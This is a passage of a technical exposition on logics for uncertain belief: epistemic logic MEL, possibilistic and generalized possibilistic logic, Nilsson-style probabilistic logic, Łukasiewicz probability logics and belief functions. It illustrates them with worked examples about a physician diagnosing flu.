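The nurse can infer ◇cold, meaning that the physician has not ruled out a cold. If the physician had ruled it out, she would believe flu, which contradicts ◇¬flu. The nurse might also know "□flu or □¬flu" without knowing which half is true, for example after hearing that the physician has received the laboratory result. This formula would be hard to interpret if it were about the nurse's own beliefs.

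### MEL and KD45

The standard logic of belief, KD45, allows boxes inside boxes. It adds two axioms of introspection: an agent who believes something believes that she believes it, and an agent who does not believe something believes that she does not believe it. Its sentences are true or false at individual states. An accessibility relation links each state to the states the agent considers possible there, and □p is true at a state if p is true at every state it is linked to.

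MEL has none of this machinery and cannot express the introspection axioms, but within its smaller language it has exactly the same theorems as KD45. Banerjee and Dubois, with Godo and Prade, extend the language to sentences such as "flu and □¬flu", which a nurse might use about a physician who wrongly rules out flu. A model is then a pair of the actual state and the physician's epistemic state. If we require the actual state to belong to the epistemic state, □p implies p, and the logic describes knowledge instead of belief. Every KD45 sentence is equivalent to one without nested boxes, so the extended logic covers everything KD45 can express about a single agent.

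Banerjee and colleagues argue that accessibility relations are artificial for this purpose. If somebody tosses a coin and hides it, what you know about the result doesn't usually depend on how the coin landed, yet an accessibility relation has to specify what you would know in each case. The argument seems right for one agent and an outside observer, but it is less persuasive for a card player, whose knowledge depends on her cards and whose opponents care what she knows about their knowledge. MEL cannot express such nested beliefs, and in 2018 Dubois and Prade still listed the extension to several agents as unexplored.

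The relation is also natural when it comes from data. If two patients have the same entries in a database, its users can't tell them apart, and □p can mean that p is true of every patient with the same entries as the patient in question. Banerjee and colleagues regard this as the natural use for the modal logic S5, whose models have such relations.

### What Kleene's third truth value means

Kleene's three-valued logic has the values 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for unknown. "Or" takes the larger value, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts from 1. Davide Ciucci and Didier Dubois translated it into MEL as follows, where a is an atomic sentence, one that contains no "not", "and" or "or":

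| Kleene's logic | MEL |
|---|---|
| a has value 1 | □a |
| a has value 0 | □¬a |
| a has value ½ | ◇a and ◇¬a |
| "a or b" has value 1 | □a or □b |
| "a and b" has value 1 | □a and □b |

The fourth row shows why the tables fail for the physician who believes "flu or cold" but neither part of it. The translation never produces □(a or b), because it puts boxes only in front of atomic sentences and their negations. Kleene's logic can count "flu or not flu" as unknown because the sentence translates to "□flu or □¬flu". This formula means that the agent knows whether the patient has flu, which is not a logical truth.

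Kleene's tables are therefore correct for a small part of MEL. They describe agents who know that certain atomic sentences are true and certain others are false, and who are completely ignorant about the rest. When information has this form, as in a database with some blank entries, the tables are convenient because a computer can evaluate any formula from the values of its atomic parts. It is a mistake, however, to read a formula in this logic as a statement about the patient. *Qualitative possibility theory*, an overview from IRIT, the Toulouse research institute where much of this work took place, reports that MEL also captures Graham Priest's three-valued logic, in which the third value stands for a contradiction.

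### Possibilistic logic

Possibilistic logic attaches degrees to beliefs. A formula (p, α) means that N(p) is at least α. From (p, α) we may infer (p, β) for any lower β, and the main rule is resolution:

from (¬p or q, α) and (p or r, β), infer (q or r, min(α, β)).

Whenever both premises are true, "q or r" is also true, so its necessity is at least that of their conjunction, which is the smaller of the two premises' necessities. A conclusion is thus as certain as the weakest premise in its proof, an idea that Dubois and Prade trace back to Theophrastus, a follower of Aristotle. A long proof is no weaker than a short one whose weakest premise is equally certain.

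Suppose that a patient's file contains four entries, where p is "the patient's child has flu", q is "the patient has flu" and s is "the patient smokes":

(if p then q, 0.8), (p, 0.6), (¬q, 0.3), (s, 0.2).

The first two entries yield q at degree 0.6. Together with the third, they yield a contradiction at degree 0.3. This is the file's inconsistency level, the highest degree at which a contradiction follows. A contradiction implies every sentence, so every sentence follows at degree 0.3, and only conclusions with a higher degree are informative. So q is accepted at degree 0.6, and the entry ¬q is overridden.

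The same result follows from the possibility degrees. A state's possibility degree is 1 minus the highest degree among the entries that are false in it, or 1 if no entry is false in it.

| State | False entries | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | (¬q, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| p and not q | (if p then q, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| not p, but q | (p, 0.6), (¬q, 0.3) | 0.4 |
| neither p nor q | (p, 0.6) | 0.4 |

The highest degree is 0.7 instead of 1, and the difference, 0.3, is the inconsistency level. In *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency*, Lang, Dubois and Prade (2013, dating from 1991) restore a state of degree 1 by adding an absurd state in which every sentence is true. They warn that conclusions from a partly inconsistent file are more brittle than those from a consistent one.

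#### How much inference costs

A file yields p at degree α exactly when its entries of degree α or more, taken without their degrees, entail p. This is because N(p) is at least α exactly when every state in which p is false also falsifies some entry of degree α or more. Jain and Basu (2026), in *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency*, prove the same result for a logic that tolerates contradictions.

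Each question therefore takes one satisfiability test, which checks whether the remaining sentences and ¬p can all be true. If the file has n different degrees, the best degree for p is one of them or 0, and a binary search finds it in at most log₂(n + 1) tests, rounded up. A thousand degrees take at most ten tests. In the patient's file, q follows at 0.6 but not at 0.8, so its best degree is 0.6. Another test shows that the entries with a degree of at least 0.6 are consistent, so 0.6 is above the inconsistency level.

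### The drowning effect

Smoking has nothing to do with the disagreement about flu, but the logic loses s as well, because its degree of 0.2 is below the inconsistency level. Researchers call this the drowning effect. In the table, s doesn't change any state's degree, because it only limits the states where s is false to at most 0.8, and every state already has a lower degree.

Besnard and Lang (2013), in their 1994 paper *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics*, explain that the inconsistency level measures how inconsistent a set of beliefs is but does not show where the inconsistency lies. In their example, two witnesses to a murder are both sure that the murderer was a woman, but one is sure that she was blonde and the other that she had brown hair. The inconsistency level is 1, and no conclusion can be more certain than that, so possibilistic logic cannot even conclude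 that the murderer was a woman.

One of several remedies is to select consistent parts of the file by comparing degrees, and to reason from those. *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013), which dates from 1993, instead compares the arguments for and against each sentence. Nothing in the patient's file supports "the patient doesn't smoke", so s survives. This method never yields both a sentence and its negation, but it can yield several sentences that cannot all be true together. It therefore loses the property that made necessity a good model of outright belief, since no epistemic state fits such conclusions.

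Besnard and Lang's own remedy is to replace the classical logic under the degrees with one in which a sentence and its negation can both be true. Jain and Basu develop this idea into a possibilistic logic with a complete set of rules. In their underlying logic, a sentence can be marked as consistent, and a contradiction about it entails everything only if it is marked this way. In the patient's file, a state in which p, s, q and ¬q are all true makes no entry false, so it has degree 1. The file then yields "q and ¬q" at 0.3, which shows where the conflict is, and still yields s at 0.2. But the logic no longer provides a way to choose between q and ¬q. Some ordinary inferences also fail. For example, ¬p no longer follows from "if p then q" and ¬q, because q might be true as well.

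Jain and Basu illustrate their logic with a self-driving car. Its camera detects a pedestrian with certainty 0.85, its radar detects none with certainty 0.75, and a third sensor reports a red light with certainty 0.9. Their measure of contradiction is 0.75, which a controller could use to trigger extra caution. However, ordinary possibilistic logic also has an inconsistency level of 0.75 here, so it still supports the conclusions that there is a pedestrian and that the light is red. The new logic would have a clear advantage if the certainty of the red light were below 0.75, because ordinary possibilistic logic would then no longer support that conclusion.

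### Generalized possibilistic logic

A list of formulas (p, α) can express that the physician is certain of flu to at least degree 0.5, but not that she isn't, nor that she is certain of either flu or a cold without specifying which. Generalized possibilistic logic (GPL), which Dubois and Prade developed with Steven Schockaert, removes this limitation in the way that MEL does for outright belief. It treats each statement "N(p) ≥ α" as a unit that is true or false, and joins the units with "not", "and" and "or". The degrees come from a finite scale 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. For every α above 0, the axioms are:

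- If N(p → q) ≥ α and N(p) ≥ α, then N(q) ≥ α.
- If N(p) ≥ α, then Π(p) = 1.
- If N(p) ≥ α, then N(p) ≥ β for every lower β.
- N(p) = 1 if p is a tautology.

These axioms are complete for possibility distributions on the scale. For a fixed α, the statements "N(p) ≥ α" behave like the boxes of MEL, so GPL amounts to one copy of MEL for each degree, with the third axiom linking the copies. If k = 1, there is only one copy, so GPL is the same as MEL.

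The nurse's inference now has a graded version. Suppose that the scale goes up in tenths and the nurse knows that the physician's certainty is at least 0.8 for "flu or cold" but below 0.6 for flu. Then N(flu) is at most 0.5, so the possibility of "not flu" is at least 0.5. An allergy has possibility at most 0.2, so a cold must have possibility at least 0.5.

The nurse can also express that the physician is certain to degree 0.5 of flu or certain to degree 0.5 of a cold. An ordinary possibilistic file always has a single least informative distribution, but this statement has two, one for each illness. A GPL theory thus describes a set of belief states the physician might have. Inference remains co-NP-complete, like checking whether an ordinary argument is valid.

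GPL can also encode rules with exceptions and programs that draw conclusions from a failure to prove something. The rule "conclude a from b unless there is proof of c" becomes "if N(b) = 1 and Π(¬c) = 1, then N(a) = 1".

### Boutilier's modal logics

GPL does not use an accessibility relation. The logic CO, from Boutilier's *Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility and Beliefs* (2013), which dates from 1992, keeps the relation but gives each state access to all the states that are at least as possible as it is. The relation is transitive and connects any two states in at least one direction, so it ranks them as a possibility distribution does, but without numbers.

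A box in CO does not mean belief. □p is true at a state if p is true at every state at least as possible as that one, and a second box covers all the states that are less possible. Boutilier defines the other notions from these two:

- p is at least as possible as q if, from every state in which q is true, there is access to one in which p is true.
- The agent believes p if □p is true at some state. This corresponds to N(p) > 0.
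- The agent is certain of p if p is true at all states. This corresponds to N(p) = 1.

The physician's states, from most to least possible, are flu, a cold and an allergy. At the state "cold", □(flu or cold) is true. At the state "flu", □flu is true, so she believes the patient has flu. Belief defined in this way satisfies the introspection axioms.

Boutilier proves that CO yields exactly the rankings that obey the rules of comparative necessity. In the stronger logic CO*, every logically possible state appears somewhere in the ranking, so the agent is certain only of tautologies.

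With the second box, CO can express that p is all the agent believes, meaning that p is true in all the most possible states and in no others. This takes a single formula for any p, whereas MEL needs □p and a separate diamond for each state in which p is true. For the physician with E = {F, C}, the MEL version is □(flu or cold), ◇flu and ◇cold. CO also allows nested beliefs and infinitely many atomic sentences, but it cannot refer to a fixed degree such as 0.6. The choice between CO and GPL therefore depends on whether the degrees themselves carry information.

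### Graded transitions and relations

*Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (Li, 2025) combines possibility with time. Each change from one state to another has a degree of possibility, and at least one change from each state has degree 1. A sequence of changes is as possible as its least possible change. If flu can turn into pneumonia with degree 0.4, and pneumonia can lead to hospital with degree 0.6, the sequence from flu to hospital has degree 0.4. The logic can express claims such as "the possibility of eventually reaching hospital is at least 0.4".

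Li proves that deciding whether any system makes a given sentence true is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm exists but can take exponential time. The corresponding problem for probabilities is undecidable. This is because taking a maximum or minimum never creates a new number, so it is enough to consider degrees that appear in the sentence. The result requires the changes to have finitely many degrees. Otherwise, the possibilities of several courses might approach 1 without any of them reaching it, and some sentences would be true only in infinite systems.

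Howlader and Liau (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Possibilistic Reasoning with Fuzzy Formal Contexts*, use graded boxes with a relation that records how interested each reader is in each document. The necessity of a class of documents for a reader is the degree to which she is interested only in that class. They give complete axioms for the necessity operators alone, but not for the full logic, which also has operators for being interested in everything in a class.

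### Where do the degrees come from?

Critics can fairly ask why "the child has flu" should have degree 0.6 and not 0.7, and the usual reply is that only the order of the degrees matters. *Possibilistic Answer Set Programming Revisited* (2012) notes that possibility degrees have a mainly qualitative interpretation, and Boutilier makes the same point about rankings. If we replace 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 in the patient's file with "almost certain", "likely", "a hunch" and "a faint suspicion", q still follows as "likely" and s still drowns.

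Under this reply, the numbers need no justification, but their order still does. If the degree of ¬q rises from 0.3 to 0.7, it exceeds that of p. The inconsistency level becomes 0.6, q is no longer an informative conclusion, and the file yields ¬q and ¬p at 0.7. Someone must therefore judge whether a doubt about the patient is stronger than the evidence about the child, even if the two come from different sources.

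Claudette Cayrol, Didier Dubois and Fayçal Touazi weaken this requirement by replacing the degrees with symbols for unknown weights, only some of which need to be ordered. To conclude q, we only need to know that ¬q is less certain than both p and "if p then q". We don't need to compare those two with each other, or any of the three with s.

Anyone who uses necessity degrees as lower bounds on probabilities cannot give this reply either. Stretching the scale changes the meaning of an inequality such as P(p) ≥ 0.6, so we need evidence for the number itself, as the physician had when she estimated the chance that her flu kit works.

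## How does probabilistic logic draw conclusions from incomplete probabilities?

When necessity degrees serve as lower bounds on probabilities, the rules of probability determine what follows from them. In 1854 George Boole asked what probabilities a sentence can have, given the probabilities of some other sentences. The American logician Theodore Hailperin solved this general problem in the 1960s and 1970s with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values of a sum under linear constraints. In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) proposed much the same approach to researchers in artificial intelligence. Many of their programs reasoned from uncertain rules, and Nilsson complained that they often combined the numbers using ad hoc techniques with little theoretical basis.

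### A linear program over states

Suppose that 60 per cent of a clinic's patients have a cough and 70 per cent have a headache, but nobody has recorded how often the two occur together. Let a be "the patient has a cough" and b "the patient has a headache", so that P(a) = 0.6 and P(b) = 0.7. There are four states, and the unknown probability w of "a and b" determines the probabilities of the other three.

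| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| a and b | w |
| a and not b | 0.6 − w |
| b and not a | 0.7 − w |
| neither | w − 0.3 |

The last row makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since none of them can be negative, w must lie in the interval from 0.3 to 0.6. Every value in that interval gives a valid probability function, so the answer is the whole interval. In general, if P(a) = p and P(b) = q, then P(a and b) lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

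The same method works for any finite list of sentences. The states are the consistent combinations of truth values for the given sentences and the sentence in question. For each given sentence, the probabilities of the states in which it is true must add up to its given probability. The probabilities of all the states must be non-negative and add up to 1. The probability of the sentence in question is also the sum over the states in which it is true, and a computer finds the smallest and largest values this sum can have. Every value between them is also possible, because a weighted average of two solutions is a solution.

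Sometimes there is no solution, because the given probabilities are incompatible. For example, "if a then b" is true whenever a is false, so its probability cannot be below 0.4 when P(a) is 0.6. When an expert and a user supply incompatible numbers, Nilsson suggests replacing them with a nearby compatible set, perhaps changing the user's numbers more than the expert's.

At the other extreme, the interval can be a single value. In every state, at least one of "p or q" and "if p then q" is true, and both are true exactly when q is. Adding their probabilities therefore counts the states with q twice and all others once, so P(q) is the sum minus 1. If the two probabilities are 6/7 and 5/7, P(q) is 4/7.

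The difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each new atomic sentence, so 20 of them can produce more than a million states. Nilsson expected most practical problems to be too large to solve directly. His approximation rounds each given probability to 0 or 1, keeps the states that match the rounded values, and then adds states by rounding probabilities the other way, starting with those closest to ½.

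### Why the intervals widen along a chain

For a single step of reasoning from p and "if p then q", the method gives

P(p) + P(if p then q) − 1 ≤ P(q) ≤ P(if p then q).

If p and the rule "if p then q" each have probability 0.9, P(q) lies between 0.8 and 0.9. Adding the rule "if q then r", also with probability 0.9, puts P(r) between 0.7 and 0.9. Each further rule in the chain with the same probability reduces the lower bound by another 0.1, so it reaches 0 after nine rules in total, while the upper bound stays at 0.9.

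The cause is the limit Kyburg used to defend a belief threshold without closure. A sentence's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability, and the uncertainty of a conclusion can be as high as the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. It reaches this sum when no two premises are false in the same state and the conclusion is false in every state where a premise is false. In the chain, this happens if p is the only false premise in states with 10 per cent of the probability, only the first rule fails in states with another 10 per cent, and so on, and the last sentence of the chain is false in all these states.

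Adding up the premises' uncertainties can overstate the conclusion's uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) describes a refinement by the philosopher Ernest Adams, who weights each premise by how essential it is to the argument. Suppose the premises p, q, r and s have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, and the conclusion is "p, and either q or r". The plain sum is 9/11. But only p is essential, so it has weight 1. Either q or r would be enough without the other, so each has weight ½, and s has weight 0 because the argument doesn't use it. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore at most 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 3/11.

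Adding a premise never widens an interval, because it can only remove probability functions from the set of compatible ones. Nilsson pointed out that this makes the method monotonic, meaning that earlier bounds still hold when premises are added.

### Getting a single number

A physician who needs a single probability for "cough and headache" has to make an assumption. If she assumes that the two symptoms are independent, the probability is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

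Nilsson, following Peter Cheeseman, considers choosing the compatible distribution with the highest entropy, the one that adds the least information to what we were given. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the states. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w(w − 0.3) = (0.6 − w)(0.7 − w),

and the solution is w = 0.42. With nothing to link the two symptoms, maximum entropy treats them as independent. In the step from p to q, with both premises at 0.9, the premises fix "p and q" at 0.8 and "p and not q" at 0.1. They leave open only how the remaining 0.1, where p is false, divides between q and "not q". Maximum entropy divides it equally, so P(q) is 0.85. As with Smets's equal split, the result depends on how we divide the states.

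Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl did much to develop in the 1980s, use independence assumptions based on knowledge of the subject. A network is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to those that directly depend on it. The variables with arrows into a given variable are called its parents. Once the parents' values are known, the variable is independent of all the others except those that can be reached by following arrows from it. The probabilities of each variable given its parents therefore determine the whole distribution. For 20 yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each, this takes at most 80 numbers, whereas an unrestricted distribution takes 1,048,575.

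Suppose that flu causes both symptoms, and that 70 per cent of the clinic's patients have it. A cough occurs in 75 per cent of patients with flu and 25 per cent of the others, and a headache in 85 and 35 per cent. The overall figures are again 0.6 and 0.7. If the symptoms are independent within each group, the probability of both is

0.7 × 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.47.

This is higher than 0.42 because a cough is now evidence for flu, and so for a headache. Both figures lie inside the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, so the original data do not determine which is right. The network's answer is better supported if the clinic has evidence for the arrows, whereas maximum entropy is a convention for cases without such evidence.

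### A logic of linear inequalities

Nilsson's method computes with given numbers but provides no language for general statements about probabilities. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo provide one in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*. Its basic formulas are linear inequalities between probabilities, such as P(flu) ≥ 2P(cold), which can be combined using "not", "and" and "or". Each formula is true or false of a given probability function. A physician can state that flu is at least twice as likely as a cold or has a probability below 0.3, which she could not do by assigning numbers to a list of sentences.

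The axioms combine propositional logic, all valid laws about linear inequalities, and four principles about probability:

- P(φ) ≥ 0.
- P(true) = 1.
- P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) = P(φ).
- Logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

These axioms are complete, and we can derive the lower bound for the two symptoms from them. The second and third give P(b) + P(not b) = 1, so P(not b) = 0.3. The first and third imply that P(a and not b) is at most P(not b), which is 0.3. So P(a and b) = P(a) − P(a and not b), which is at least 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

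The logic's satisfiability problem is NP-complete because any satisfiable formula can be satisfied with only a few states of positive probability. This is because a system of k linear equations that has a non-negative solution has one with at most k positive unknowns. The symptoms give three equations, one for each symptom and one for the total, and three states are enough at either end of the interval. At w = 0.3 the state "neither" has probability 0, and at w = 0.6 the state "a and not b" does.

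### Events without a probability

In standard probability theory, a probability function need not give a value to every set of states. The sets that have a value are called measurable. Fagin and colleagues also consider the case where some sentences express sets that are not measurable, and in that case their logic becomes one about belief functions.

The physician's original evidence shows why, because her probabilities were for the reliability of the flu kit and the fever, not for the illnesses. If each state specifies both how reliable the evidence is and which illness the patient has, the states fall into three blocks, and only the blocks and their unions have probabilities.

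| Block | Possible illnesses | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| kit works | flu | 0.5 |
| kit fails, fever reliable | flu, cold | 0.3 |
| both fail | flu, cold, allergy | 0.2 |

"Flu" is true throughout the first block but in only part of each of the other two, so it has no probability of its own. Its inner measure, the highest probability of any measurable set inside it, is 0.5, and its outer measure, the lowest probability of any measurable set that contains it, is 1. These are the physician's belief and plausibility for flu. Every belief function over finitely many states can be constructed this way, with one block for each focal set.

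In the axioms, the third principle has to go, because inner measures are not additive. Its replacement is a series of inequalities that begins with

Bel(φ or ψ) ≥ Bel(φ) + Bel(ψ) − Bel(φ and ψ)

and continues with counterparts for three or more sentences. Satisfiability remains NP-complete.

Some conclusions stay the same after this change and others become weaker. If a and b have belief 0.6 and 0.7, the belief in "a and b" still lies between 0.3 and 0.6. But the values 6/7 and 5/7, which fixed P(q) at 4/7 when they were probabilities, now allow any belief in q from 4/7 to 5/7. The belief reaches 5/7 when q has mass 5/7, "p or q" has mass 1/7 and the set of all states has mass 1/7.

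In 2002, Halpern and Pucella published a similar logic for reasoning about the highest probability that any function in a credal set gives to a sentence. Its satisfiability problem is also NP-complete.

### "Probable" as a matter of degree

*Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 1995) instead uses formulas that contain no arithmetic but can be true to a degree. The idea came from Petr Hájek and Dagmar Harmancová, who had medical expert systems in mind. "Flu is probable" is a vague sentence, and it seems truer the higher the probability of flu. So in this logic Pr(φ) stands for the sentence "φ is probable", and its degree of truth is P(φ). The sentence φ itself is still either true or false.

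The basic sentences of the outer layer have the form Pr(φ), and they are joined by connectives from the many-valued logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. These connectives work as follows on degrees x and y, with x = 0.6 and y = 0.7 as an example.

| Connective | Degree | For x = 0.6, y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x | 0.4 |
| x → y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 1 |
| strong "and", x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 |
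| weak "and" | min(x, y) | 0.6 |
| weak "or" | max(x, y) | 0.7 |
| strong "or", x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 1 |

The two versions of "and" give the linear program's lower and upper bounds on the probability of "cough and headache". The two versions of "or" likewise give the bounds for "cough or headache", which are 0.7 and 1.

The implication is fully true when the degree x of its first part is at most the degree y of its second part. Otherwise, its degree is 1 − (x − y). With probabilities of 0.7 for flu and 0.2 for a cold, Pr(flu) → Pr(cold) has degree 0.5. We can read this formula as "flu is not much more probable than a cold". Gödel's implication, which the comparative logics used, would give 0.2, the degree of the second part, however large the gap is.

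Three axioms describe probability:

- Pr(φ → ψ) → (Pr(φ) → Pr(ψ))
- not Pr(false)
- Pr(φ or ψ) ↔ ((Pr(φ) → Pr(φ and ψ)) → Pr(ψ))

By a further rule, Pr(φ) holds for every φ that classical logic proves. The first axiom expresses the bound for reasoning from p and "if p then q", since it is fully true when P(ψ) is at least P(φ → ψ) + P(φ) − 1. The third axiom expresses additivity. Its inner implication has degree 1 − P(φ) + P(φ and ψ), so its right-hand side has degree P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ and ψ). If the two symptoms are independent, the probability of "cough or headache" is therefore 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.88. Together with the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic, these principles are enough to derive everything that follows from a finite set of premises. *Reasoning about uncertainty of fuzzy events* reports that researchers have used the same design for necessity, possibility and belief functions.

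### Why the degrees do not collapse

A theorem of Dubois and Prade limits how probability can be combined with many-valued logic. Suppose an agent's confidence in "φ and ψ" depends only on her confidence in each part, and never falls when her confidence in either part rises. Suppose also that her confidence in "not φ" is 1 minus her confidence in φ, that contradictions get 0, and that logically equivalent sentences get the same degree of confidence. Then her confidence in every sentence is 0 or 1.

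To prove this, take any φ and suppose that its degree x is no higher than that of "not φ" (if it is higher, swap the two). "φ and φ" is equivalent to φ, so combining x with x gives x. The degree of "not φ" is at least x, so combining x with it also gives at least x. But "φ and not φ" is a contradiction and has degree 0. So x is 0, and "not φ" has degree 1.

No numerical framework lets us compute the value of every compound formula from the values of its parts. The probability of φ determines that of "not φ", but the probabilities of two formulas don't generally determine that of their conjunction. In possibility theory, we can compute the necessity of a conjunction from the necessities of its parts, but if φ has necessity 0, the necessity of "not φ" could be anything from 0 to 1. Kleene's tables cover every connective, but contradictions aren't always false in them, since "flu and not flu"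 is unknown when "flu" is unknown.

The two-layer logic avoids the collapse because it applies its truth tables only outside Pr. Inside the brackets the sentences are classical, and we find the probability of "a and b" by adding up the probabilities of the states where both are true. Outside, Pr(a) ⊙ Pr(b) is a different formula, whose degree is a lower bound on that probability and need not equal it. Hájek (2006) likewise notes that fuzzy logic, unlike probability, computes the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. Nilsson had called a sentence's probability its truth value, but the philosophers Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams rejected that usage for this reason. Their objection doesn't affect Nilsson's calculations, which always use the probabilities of the states.

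### Translating between the two designs

The operator Δ, which turns every degree below 1 into 0, makes a graded sentence simply true or false. "Flu is at least twice as probable as a cold" is then

Δ((Pr(cold) ⊕ Pr(cold)) → Pr(flu)).

Strong "or" cannot exceed 1, but this causes no error here, because if a cold has a probability above 0.5, flu has one below 0.5 and the formula is correctly false. Translation also works in the other direction. Every Łukasiewicz connective computes with sums, differences, minima and maxima, so a claim that a formula is fully true amounts to a combination of linear inequalities, which the logic of Fagin and colleagues can express. In 2020, Baldi, Cintula and Noguera worked out general translations that preserve which conclusions follow from which premises.

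Supporters of the many-valued design argue that it achieves the same expressive power with simpler formulas and axioms, but it only moves the arithmetic into the truth tables. The stronger reason to choose this design is to make graded statements, such as "not much more probable than", without setting a cut-off.

### Adding knowledge and action

Both designs so far describe a single probability function. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2025) studies models in which every state has its own probability function and is linked to other states, which are either those an agent cannot rule out or the possible outcomes of an action. The degree of □Pr(φ) is the lowest degree of Pr(φ) in any linked state, and the degree of ◇Pr(φ) is the highest, so the two formulas express lower and upper probabilities. The sentence □Pr(φ) ↔ ◇Pr(φ) has degree 1 minus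 the difference between the two. If the probabilities an agent cannot rule out for "cough and headache" range from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent has certainty 0.7 about its probability.

In one example, a robot fetches the right item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. The formula Pr(item) → [switch]Pr(item) means that flipping the light switch doesn't lower the probability of success much. Its degree of truth is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4 when the light is initially on and 1 when it is initially off.

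Deciding whether a conclusion follows from finitely many premises is PSPACE-complete in this logic. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. It includes NP, and researchers expect it to be strictly larger. The problem is at least this hard because ordinary modal logic is already PSPACE-complete. To show that it is no harder, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár describe an algorithm that searches for a counterexample one state at a time. At each state, it guesses a short list of positive probabilities, as in the logic of Fagin and colleagues, checks that they fit, and erases its work before moving on.

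The theorem covers models in which each state has links to only finitely many others. Without this limit, an action could have infinitely many outcomes, in which p has probability 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The upper probability of p is then 1 although no outcome gives p probability 1, and some formulas that hold in every finite model are false in this model. Li's logic of graded transitions needed finitely many degrees for a similar reason. If the formulas contain no multiplication or division of degrees, the theorem holds for all models.

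That logic does not allow boxes inside Pr, so it cannot express how probable it is that somebody knows something. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2026), in *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic*, allow operators for knowledge and action both inside and outside Pr. Suppose K_n and K_d mean "the nurse knows" and "the physician knows". The degree of Pr_n(K_d flu) is then the nurse's probability that the physician knows the patient has flu. The degree of K_n Pr_d(flu) is the lowest probability that, for all the nurse knows, the physician might give to flu. The degree of Pr_n([test] K_d flu) is the nurse's probability that the physician will know the patient has flu after a test.

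With the extension, the complexity is still PSPACE-complete under the same limit on links. Fagin and Halpern's 1994 logic of knowledge and probability uses linear inequalities instead. It allows statements about the probability of a probability, which the 2026 logic excludes, and deciding validity is EXPTIME-complete in some of its versions. But each inequality can mention only one agent, so the logic can't directly express that the nurse and the physician consider flu equally likely.

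Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár also identify two families of if-then rules for which the satisfiability of a set of rules can be decided in polynomial time. One family allows only box-like operators outside Pr, and the other mainly diamond-like ones. Neither allows degrees to be multiplied or divided. A rule can express that one action is not much more likely to succeed than another. But in the family with boxes, no rule can express that an action does not lower a probability by much, or that a probability is definitely at least 0.7.

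## How do belief functions match a logic of belief?

If a nurse can give a probability to "the physician believes that the patient has flu", she can do the same for every other proposition about the patient. These probabilities form a belief function. On this reading, Bel(X) is the probability that an agent believes X, or that the evidence proves X, not the probability that X is true.

The physician assigned masses of 0.5 to {F}, 0.3 to {F, C} and 0.2 to the full set. Each set is the epistemic state her evidence would justify in one case, such as {F} if the kit works. □X is true in the epistemic states that lie inside X, so its probability is the total mass of those states, which is the definition of Bel(X). Similarly, Pl(X) is the probability of ◇X.

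### Probability of provability

Dubois and colleagues trace the idea to Enrique Ruspini, who in 1986 described Bel(X) as the probability of the support for X, meaning the propositions that imply X. He called the focal sets epistemic sets and suggested building a logic of belief functions on the modal logic S5.

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, expressed the idea in terms of proof. Given several logical theories, each with its own axioms and probability, the belief in X is the total probability of the theories from which X follows. The existence of a proof is an ordinary probabilistic event, uncertain only because we don't know which axioms hold.

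Smets wrote Bel(X) as P(□X) in 1988. In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013), a paper from 1990, he argued that Ruspini's and Pearl's readings are identical. These readings account for an agent's degrees of belief at a single time, but he left open whether they also account for how those degrees should change when the agent learns something. Gregory Provan showed that Dempster's rule for combining evidence corresponds to combining the logical clauses that support a conclusion, and he computed the results with programs that keep track of assumptions.

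*Evidence Against Evidence Theory (?!)* (2017) argues that this reading has the unwelcome consequence that the theory models a set of experts rather than the world. That fairly describes the physician's 0.5 for flu, which is the probability that her kit works.

### The theorem

A belief function on sentences gives 1 to every tautology, 0 to every contradiction and the same value to logically equivalent sentences. It also satisfies the inequalities that take the place of additivity, beginning with

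Bel(φ or ψ) ≥ Bel(φ) + Bel(ψ) − Bel(φ and ψ).

For three sentences, the right-hand side adds the beliefs in each sentence, subtracts the beliefs in the conjunction of each pair, and adds the belief in the conjunction of all three. The inequalities for longer lists alternate signs in the same way.

Dubois and colleagues prove that, with finitely many atomic sentences, Bel is a belief function if and only if there is a probability P on the formulas of MEL such that Bel(φ) = P(□φ) for every sentence φ.

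To prove one direction, start with P. If φ is a tautology, □φ is an axiom of MEL and has probability 1. Nobody in MEL believes a contradiction, so contradictions get 0. If φ and ψ are equivalent, so are □φ and □ψ. This leaves the inequalities. P is additive, so

P(□φ or □ψ) = P(□φ) + P(□ψ) − P(□φ and □ψ).

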